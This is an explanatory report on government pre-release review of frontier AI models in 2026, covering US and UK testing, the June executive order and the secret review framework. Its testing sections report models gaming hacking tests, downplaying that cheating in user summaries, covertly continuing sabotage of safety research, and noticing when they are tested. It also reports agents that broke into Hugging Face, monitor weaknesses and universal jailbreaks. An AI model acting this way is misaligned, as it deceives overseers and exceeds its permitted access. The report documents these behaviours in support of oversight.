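# Government scrutiny and pre-release review of frontier AI model launches

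## What is pre-release review, and how did it begin?

In pre-release review, a government, or testers it relies on, examines an artificial intelligence model before the developer offers it to the public. The testers mostly look for abilities that people could misuse to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological and chemical weapons. Review began in 2023 as a promise by companies to allow it. In 2026 it became a normal step in the largest American launches, and in June of that year the US government issued an order that took two already released models offline.

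Frontier models, the ones that draw this attention, are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls it "a moving relative benchmark". The think tank says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead in building such models, and that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build them. US policy also has a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model that the director of the National Security Agency finds to be above a classified threshold of hacking ability.

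### The stages of a launch

A model reaches different people at different times, and what a government can learn or change depends on when it looks.

A model is first trained, which means that computers adjust the numbers inside it, called parameters, over weeks or months until it performs well. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do this arithmetic, to train GPT-6 Astra in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An outsider can find out early on how big such a run is and who is paying for it, but it is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do once it is finished.

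Internal use follows training and often overlaps with it. The developer's staff use the model, sometimes as an agent that takes actions on a computer with little supervision. Harm can happen at this stage, before the model has launched. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill at the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company then paused some of its training for two weeks. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an evaluation, added by the time of Astra's launch, that a model must pass before staff may use it. A government review in the last weeks before a launch comes too late to prevent an accident of this kind.

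Next, the developer's staff and outside experts test the model thoroughly. They measure what it can do and attack its safeguards, the measures that are supposed to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Government testers usually join at this stage. They could start sooner, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that at a meeting on August 4, 2026, US officials encouraged companies to hand over versions as close to public release as possible. A near-final version is the best guide to what the public will get, but testing it leaves the least time to fix problems.

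Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before general release, typically so that they can fix their own software before attackers have the same tool. A government can intervene at this stage by influencing which organisations are chosen. Under the US arrangements of 2026, officials may have access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) is one of several reports that instead count the 30 days back from the public launch, which would put the government's access later than the arrangements specify.

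General release is the last stage, when anyone, or any paying customer, can use the model. A closed model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can still restrict it or switch it off. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies, so a government's only chance to intervene is before release. Yet Axios reported that the White House excluded open-weight models from its review.

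Astra went through the later stages quickly. On September 1 OpenAI announced that a small group of testers would get access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities first. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days".

### Five forms of scrutiny

People use "review", "approval" and "regulation" almost interchangeably for what governments do at these points. It helps to separate five things.

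Disclosure means that a developer hands over information about a model, including that it exists, how much computing power went into it, and what the company's own tests found. Nobody outside the company gets access to the model. OpenAI only disclosed information in August 2026, when it decided to slow the release of Astra and told the administration of its plans. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official stressed that the company had shared its plans voluntarily.

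In voluntary testing, the developer decides whether to let government testers use the model, and a bad result has no automatic consequence. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the government's later review of Astra as voluntary and said, "But we of course did it."

In a staged release, a company first gives a model to a few chosen users and widens access later. The company may do this on its own initiative or after a request from officials. In June 2026, OpenAI followed such a request by initially giving GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, though Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called this voluntary too. The two kinds of release look the same from outside, which causes much of the argument over government control of AI.

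Under a licensing system, a developer may not legally release a model without permission. If the government doesn't respond, the developer has to wait, whereas under voluntary testing it can go ahead. Before June 2026, people in Washington had been discussing an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new drugs in the United States. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that a clause in the president's June order "slams the door" on the idea. The Center for American Progress argues that the country got a licensing system anyway, in practice if not in law.

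Recall takes a model away from people who already have it. The one clear American case is the Fable order, the Commerce Department's directive of June 12, 2026 about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred only foreign nationals from the models, but Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company concluded that it had to shut both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), called the order unprecedented.

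One launch can involve several of these. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI first disclosed its plans and the model's capabilities to officials, then narrowed the launch at their request.

### Who does what in Washington

No single US agency runs the review. The main bodies are these:

- The White House coordinates the work, keeps the text of the review procedure and deals with the companies over launches.
- The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, and it also administers export controls, the power behind the Fable order.
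- The National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as covered.
- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, looks after the defence of civilian government networks and helps outside operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities.
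- Congress could turn any of this into binding law. Altman told Axios in September 2026 that he had expected it to pass a "basic framework" after he testified in 2023, and that it had not.

### From promises to policy

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have their systems tested for security before release, partly by outsiders. The promises themselves set no penalty for breaking them.

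President Biden added a legal duty that October with *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to report the training to the Commerce Department, along with its measures to protect the model from theft and the results of its safety tests. By outside estimates, no model then on the market had reached that size. A company can work out in advance whether it will cross such a threshold, but computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, and a smaller model with better training can be more dangerous. American policy in 2026 relies on measured hacking ability instead. The NYU Stern Center considers that a better basis, and it is probably right, though outsiders can't check the measure because it is classified.

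Britain and the United States announced institutes to test AI models in the same week of November 2023. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, and the United States placed its institute inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institutes got access to models by agreement. In the summer of 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was working with the US institute to give it early access to the company's next foundation model (PetaPixel, *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access*, 2024).

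Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The US institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". Britain had renamed its own body the AI Security Institute a few months earlier. Testing could continue after the repeal because it was based on agreements with the companies, not on the order's reporting rule.

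The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes Trump's approach up to June 2026 as "largely hands-off". His administration still issued plenty of AI policy. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, lists orders on education, cybersecurity and the export of American AI technology, a December 2025 order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and recommendations to Congress in March 2026. Little of this concerned what a company had to do before releasing a model, and when the administration did address regulation, it mostly sought to limit regulation by the states.

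On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, but gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software. It had also been discussing the model's abilities with US officials. The first big restriction of 2026 was therefore a company's own decision, and the government intervened later.

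Trump was due to sign an order on pre-release review on May 21 but called off the signing because he worried the order would get "in the way" of the American lead over China, CBS News reported in *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. He signed a revised version on June 2. Accounts of the changes differ. Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference, a cut in the government's access from 90 days to 30. The Next Web described the earlier draft as mandatory, which would make the revision a much larger retreat. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review and gave officials 60 days to design it.

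*White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (Manila Times, 2026) called this an about-face. It was one for the White House, but less of a break for CAISI, since voluntary testing had gone on under both presidents. The larger change was that intelligence officials and the president's own staff now took part, and took an interest in who would get a model and when. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by July the administration was dictating which companies could have early access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

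### Timeline of 2026

- April 7: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it to selected partners.
- May 21: Trump called off the signing of a draft order on frontier models.
- June 2: Trump signed the order that set up voluntary review.
- June 9: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, as DW reported.
- June 12: The Commerce Department issued the Fable order, and Anthropic took both models offline for more than two weeks.
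- June 26: OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request.
- July 9: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly, after a green light from the administration.
- Mid-July: The White House launched the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- July 21: Google said that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release.
- August 3: The White House said that it had finished the review framework on time but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
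- August 4: Officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others.
- August 7: News broke that OpenAI was slowing Astra down because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability.
- September 3: OpenAI began the staged release of GPT-6 Astra, which the administration had reviewed.
- October 6: Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals, with three tiers of access to its cyber-capable models.
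- October 13: The framework was still unpublished, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

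## What do government testers do with a model before its release?

OpenAI published a detailed account of how Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models the company launched in the summer of 2026. The testers measured how well Sol could attack computer networks, looked for signs that it would sabotage safety research, and tried to get past its safeguards. Much less is public about the American test. According to AlgeriaTech, a news site that cites VentureBeat, America's CAISI also tested Sol, and OpenAI could widen access once that testing was over.

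### The agreement

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. That November, it and its British counterpart published the results of a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, a list similar to today's. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

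On May 5, 2026, CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, outlined the terms in its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI may evaluate models before their public release, continue testing them afterwards and do research with the companies. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not name the models.

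Meta was missing from the list. In June the White House publicly called on the company to submit its models too, which *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) describes as pressure to join a voluntary programme. Meta has since joined five other companies in signing voluntary safety commitments at the White House on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December the White House said that six companies, again including Meta, would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Neither promise is the testing agreement that the White House wanted in June, and companies pick and pay their own auditors, whereas CAISI's testers work for the government.

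### What the testers receive

To find out whether a model's safeguards hold, testers need the version customers get, with the safeguards on. That version is unsuitable for measuring ability, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST.

A private test of Sol illustrates the difference this can make. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received several pre-release versions, including a "railfree" one with fewer restrictions. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the likely launch version set records on three of four knowledge tests, but the railfree version was the one that beat every earlier model on a task about the screening of DNA orders. A tester with only the launch version could have underestimated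 the model on that task.

Testers may also get information that no customer sees. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, UK AISI's access included Sol's full chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. For the safeguard tests, UK AISI also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the automated monitor that decides what to block, and a live view of how the system labelled each message. Real attackers have none of this, so if testers fail to break a safeguard, that is fairly strong evidence that it works. Any weakness they do find might take an outsider much longer to discover.

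Testers have little time before a release. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations access on June 3, which was 23 days before the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and 36 days before the broad release. OpenAI describes UK AISI's work on the safeguards only as "several rounds". Computing costs also limit the work. In its largest hacking tests, UK AISI lets a model process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, so ten attempts can use a billion.

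Specialists from other agencies may join CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, but the centre's mandate, set out under its new name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations. The classified benchmark for hacking ability is a separate process that CISA, the Treasury and the NSA are setting up jointly, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

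### Measuring what a model can do

According to NIST's page, CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Hacking is the easiest of these to test realistically, because testers can build a computer network and watch the model attack it.

UK AISI uses two kinds of cyber task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the right text or doesn't. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack is a long chain of steps across many machines, so UK AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network that a model must take over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

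The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish this range, The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. On expert-level flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs.

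The lead did not last, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that UK AISI published results in mid-May showing that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both. GPT-5.6 Sol then did better still on The Last Ones. It also came within two steps of finishing Doing Life, another range, which has antivirus software on every machine.

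| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Result on another range |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Did not complete Cooling Tower |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Reached step 21 of 23 on Doing Life in 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | Reached step 21 of 23 on Doing Life in 3 of 10 |

Tests like these go out of date quickly. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, though it was unclear whether this was a one-time jump.

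UK AISI draws limited conclusions when a model completes a test range. After the first Mythos test, it concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it was inside and someone had told it to attack. It reached much the same conclusion about Sol. The Last Ones range has no defenders who respond to an intrusion, and it does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI said in its Mythos report that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

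### How much ten attempts can tell

A model can succeed at a task in one attempt and fail in the next, so testers repeat the task and report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Sol succeeded at The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, a pass rate of 70%. Testers want to know the rate they would see after thousands of attempts, and ten give only a rough estimate of it.

The usual measure of this roughness is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of attempts. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, it is about 14.5 percentage points. Extending the range about twice that far on either side of the pass rate gives a 95% interval, meaning that the method produces a range containing the true rate 95 times in 100. The Wilson interval, which is somewhat better for small samples, is 40% to 89% for Sol and 6% to 51% for GPT-5.5, which had 2 successes in 10.

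These ranges overlap. Is Sol really better, then? Probably. If both models had the same true rate and shared nine successes over twenty attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The flag challenges point the same way without settling it: OpenAI gives UK AISI's scores as 95.0% ± 9.8 for Sol and 85.0% ± 11.6 for GPT-5.5, and those ranges overlap too. (The top of Sol's range would be above 100%, a sign that the simple formula works badly for scores near the limit.)

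Failures should be interpreted with the same caution. Sol completed Doing Life in none of its ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 25% would fail ten times in a row more than 5% of the time. A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can try again. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 97%, though on a real network the earlier failures might alert the defenders.

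Cheating can also make a score unreliable. In UK AISI's hacking tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert in UK AISI's systems. METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, detected so much cheating by Sol that it did not consider its main measurement robust.

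### Biology, chemistry and loss of control

Testers assess biological risk with substitutes, mostly exam questions and laboratory troubleshooting, because the biological equivalent of a cyber range would mean letting a model help to make a pathogen. One set has 350 virology questions, each followed by several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Human virologists averaged 22.1% when SecureBio tested them, and Sol scored 55.5% in OpenAI's own run. Sol's score is impressive, but the test measures knowledge, and much of the difficulty of laboratory work is hands-on. OpenAI treats Sol as highly capable in this area as a precaution and accepts that laboratory studies with people might change that judgement.

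Another concern is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it in ways they don't notice or can't stop. UK AISI tested a narrow version of this by checking whether Sol would secretly sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant. It found no confirmed cases in ordinary research tasks. When the testers then placed Sol in the middle of work where sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, the same share as GPT-5.5 and half that of GPT-5.4. In 76% of those cases, Sol discussed the sabotage in its chain of thought but didn't mention it to the user.

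UK AISI itself called the results initial evidence. Sol showed some awareness of being tested in 3.2% of the ordinary runs and 9% of the continuation runs, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. These figures count only the runs in which Sol's awareness appeared in its writing.

UK AISI also checked whether an overseer could catch Sol misbehaving. Monitors that read the model's chain of thought remained effective, but monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable. In an exercise that asked for impossibly good results, Sol sometimes cheated, acknowledged the cheating in its chain of thought, and then played it down in its summary for the user. A tester who sees only a model's finished answers will miss some of this behaviour, which is a good argument for giving government testers access to the chain of thought.

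### Testing the safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. In a safeguard test, testers assume the model can do something harmful and measure how hard it is for a user to get that help. A very capable model may have strong safeguards, while a less capable one may have hardly any.

Safeguard tests are also scored differently from capability tests. Pass rates suit capability tests, but a single reliable way around a safeguard is enough to show a serious gap, and no number of failed attacks proves that there isn't one. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. They record whether they found one, how long it took, and how much of the model's ability remains when someone uses it.

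OpenAI's own figures show that a good test result can easily mislead. The company used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best attack found, almost the same as without the attack. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded in 10.0% of tasks at first and in none after OpenAI made improvements. The four private organisations also found problems, all of which OpenAI says it dealt with before launch.

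Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, with no apparent loss of skill. The 0% result covered only one attack, so it was weak evidence about attacks that nobody had tried yet. UK AISI's result better indicates how Sol's safeguards would hold up against skilled people, even after allowing for the testers' inside knowledge.

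### What the developer hears and what the public can read

In the British safeguard tests, UK AISI reported each jailbreak to OpenAI, which reproduced it and changed the system, and then the testers tried again. By launch, OpenAI had worked on all the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the model anyway and promised more testing. The arrangement did not require the model to pass the tests before launch. CAISI's agreements likewise refer to "voluntary product improvements".

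Publication is more uneven. UK AISI published its Mythos results itself, but its findings on Sol reached the public in a summary by OpenAI, the model's developer. The summary includes some unflattering findings, which makes it more credible, but OpenAI kept a fuller internal report on the safeguards private because parts of it could help attackers. The public may see less British work in future. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked in September for American review to come before UK AISI's tests. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

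In June 2026, US officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration put the June order into effect, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published at least one report, on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on June 16. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models, though GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. The US government has not published what it found in GPT-5.6 before that model's release.

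The centre that runs these tests is small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. The June order did not mention the centre, an omission that Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, called "hard to ignore" in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Congress has not written the centre's role into law either, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so an administration can change it at will.

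By October the centre had its new name, which includes "Super Intelligence", and the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers expect the move to bring the testers more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the industry, and outsiders cannot check while the centre publishes so little.

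## What does the US review framework of 2026 ask of developers?

Before a developer releases a model with very strong hacking skills, the review framework asks it to find out from the government whether the model is covered, give officials up to 30 days with the model, and agree with them on which organisations should get it next. This outline is public, in section 3 of the June 2026 order, but the details are in a seven-page document that the White House has refused to publish. Most of what outsiders know about the details comes from people who heard what officials told companies on August 4, and a little comes from a lawsuit.

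### Section 3, step by step

Under the White House text, Trump assigned the work to three officials: the Treasury secretary; the secretary of war, acting through the director of the NSA; and the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult the national cyber director, who runs the White House office for cybersecurity policy; the president's science and technology adviser; and the Commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. CAISI's testers belong to NIST, so they could influence the work only indirectly, if at all.

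The officials first had to create a classified benchmarking process to test how well a model can hack, and set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. Only hacking ability counts toward that threshold, so a model that did alarmingly well on biology tests but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn its model's score.

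The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The order is unclear about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both, because "such a determination" comes directly after a phrase about setting the threshold. The usual reading is that the director at least decides model by model. The order sets no deadline for this decision and provides no appeal, and under section 5 it gives nobody a right that a court could enforce.

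A developer can ask for a determination of whether a model is covered while it is still under development. If it is, the developer can then let officials use it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". A shorter period, such as a week, would also fit the text. The access comes with terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Companies care about these terms because a stolen frontier model would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service. The framework leaves open whether officials get their own copy of the model or only use it on the developer's servers.

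The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Another section of the order allows for giving covered models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, so they are natural candidates. But there are no criteria for choosing partners, and no rule for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government.

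Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section also sets no score that a model must reach and gives officials no decision to make when the 30 days are over. The disclaimer covers only section 3, though, and ten days later the government used a different power for the Fable order. This is one reason people dispute whether the framework is voluntary in practice.

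### An example with dates

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, Heron, to trusted partners on May 3, 2027, and to the public on June 1.

- March 1: The company asks the government whether Heron, which is still in training, will be covered.
- March 22: The NSA director decides that it will.
- April 3: Officials get access to Heron, 30 days before the planned partner release.
- Mid-April: The company and the officials settle the list of partners.
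- May 3: The partners get Heron and start looking for flaws in their own software.
- June 1: The company releases Heron to everyone.

By the public launch, officials will have had Heron for 59 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the period only as 30 days "before release". If that meant the public release, the government would get Heron on May 2, one day before the partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, counts the days correctly. The framework might count them differently from the order, but nobody has reported that it does.

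The schedule is tighter than it looks because officials want a near-final version, so Heron would have to be almost ready by April 3, two months before launch. If the company keeps improving it after that, the public gets a model that officials have not fully examined. A developer that planned no partner stage would have no date to count back from, because the order is written for staged releases.

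### From 90 days to 30

The plan was narrower at first. At the beginning of May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering making the Pentagon test models used by federal, state and local governments. The national cyber director's office had just held two meetings about the dangers of models like Mythos Preview, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. Later that month, the plan became a review of frontier models before release, regardless of the customer. The Pentagon kept a large role through the NSA, which is part of the Department of War.

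The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR. After Trump called off the signing on May 21, officials kept working, and a list of records the government later produced in a lawsuit includes a draft dated May 24. The order Trump signed on June 2 set the limit at 30 days. BGR found only one other notable change, which added the Commerce secretary to the officials the framework's drafters had to consult.

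The accounts that call the May draft mandatory, including one by Tech Jack Solutions, are probably wrong, because BGR is unlikely to have left such a large change off its list. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also found the signed order almost the same as the leaked draft. Some accounts may, however, refer to an earlier version.

The cut from 90 days to 30 was a bigger concession to the companies than the same critic thought. The critic considered it very small, given how Trump had talked about the draft. If AI models' hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, 90 days is more than half the doubling time and 30 days is about a fifth. A model held back for the full 90 days could easily lose its lead before any partner had used it.

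### What people have reported about the framework

The framework is dated July 31, one day before the officials' deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, neither they nor Meta had seen the details just before the August 4 meeting. Both reports can be right if officials revised the draft after the companies commented. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Forlini was unsure whether the text was final.

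People briefed on the meeting described the contents to Axios. The table compares their account with the order.

| Subject | June 2026 order | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded |
| Reviewers | NSA director decides coverage, with several agencies involved | Officials from various offices, with no single agency in charge |
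| Security during review | Terms on confidentiality, insider risk and more | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | No names or criteria reported |

The order's definition of a covered model concerns only hacking, while the framework's "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. Sources told Axios and Nolan that the framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor a national security risk. If they are right, a developer could read all seven pages and still not know whether its next model was covered. The classified threshold may determine that, but the developer would then depend on the NSA to tell it.

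The exemption for open-weight models comes from the framework, since the order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. Axios also reported a clause stating that nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them. It is less clear how the framework treats them before release, when every model is still closed and its developer may not have decided whether to publish the parameters. Nolan found that even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review. As described, the exemption applies regardless of nationality, but it matters mainly to American developers such as Nvidia, because Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA anyway. Critics object that the exemption excludes from review some of the models that worry Washington most.

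The exemption may be temporary. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). No report of a decision had appeared by early December.

The limits on employees' access could be the framework's most demanding term or a fairly routine one, because it is unclear from the published accounts which employees Axios' sources meant. Nolan takes the limits to mean that a developer's own staff could use the model less, or not at all, while the government examined it. That would be a serious burden for companies that use unreleased models in their daily work, and it would give the government some influence over internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the order lists insider risk among the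 conditions on the government's access, so the limits may instead apply to government employees who handle the model.

Much else is unknown, including how long the NSA takes to decide, what officials do when they find a serious problem, and whether a company can contest a finding. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment on this and Britain did not reply, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments at all.

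### The attempt to get the text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. Two weeks later, the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been revealed "very partly". Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

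In September the two sides also reached an agreement over the request, but on October 30 the government refused to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, describes the refusal most fully. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, but it had to supply an index describing each record.

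One record is the framework itself, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that identify the trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the latest is dated September 17. So officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. This fits the expectation of Semafor's sources that the framework would mirror reviews already under way.

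The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that, in the joint choice of partners, companies propose customers and officials clear some or all of them. "Cleared" implies a stronger government role than "collaborate", the word used in the order, but the index doesn't show whether officials ever rejected a name.

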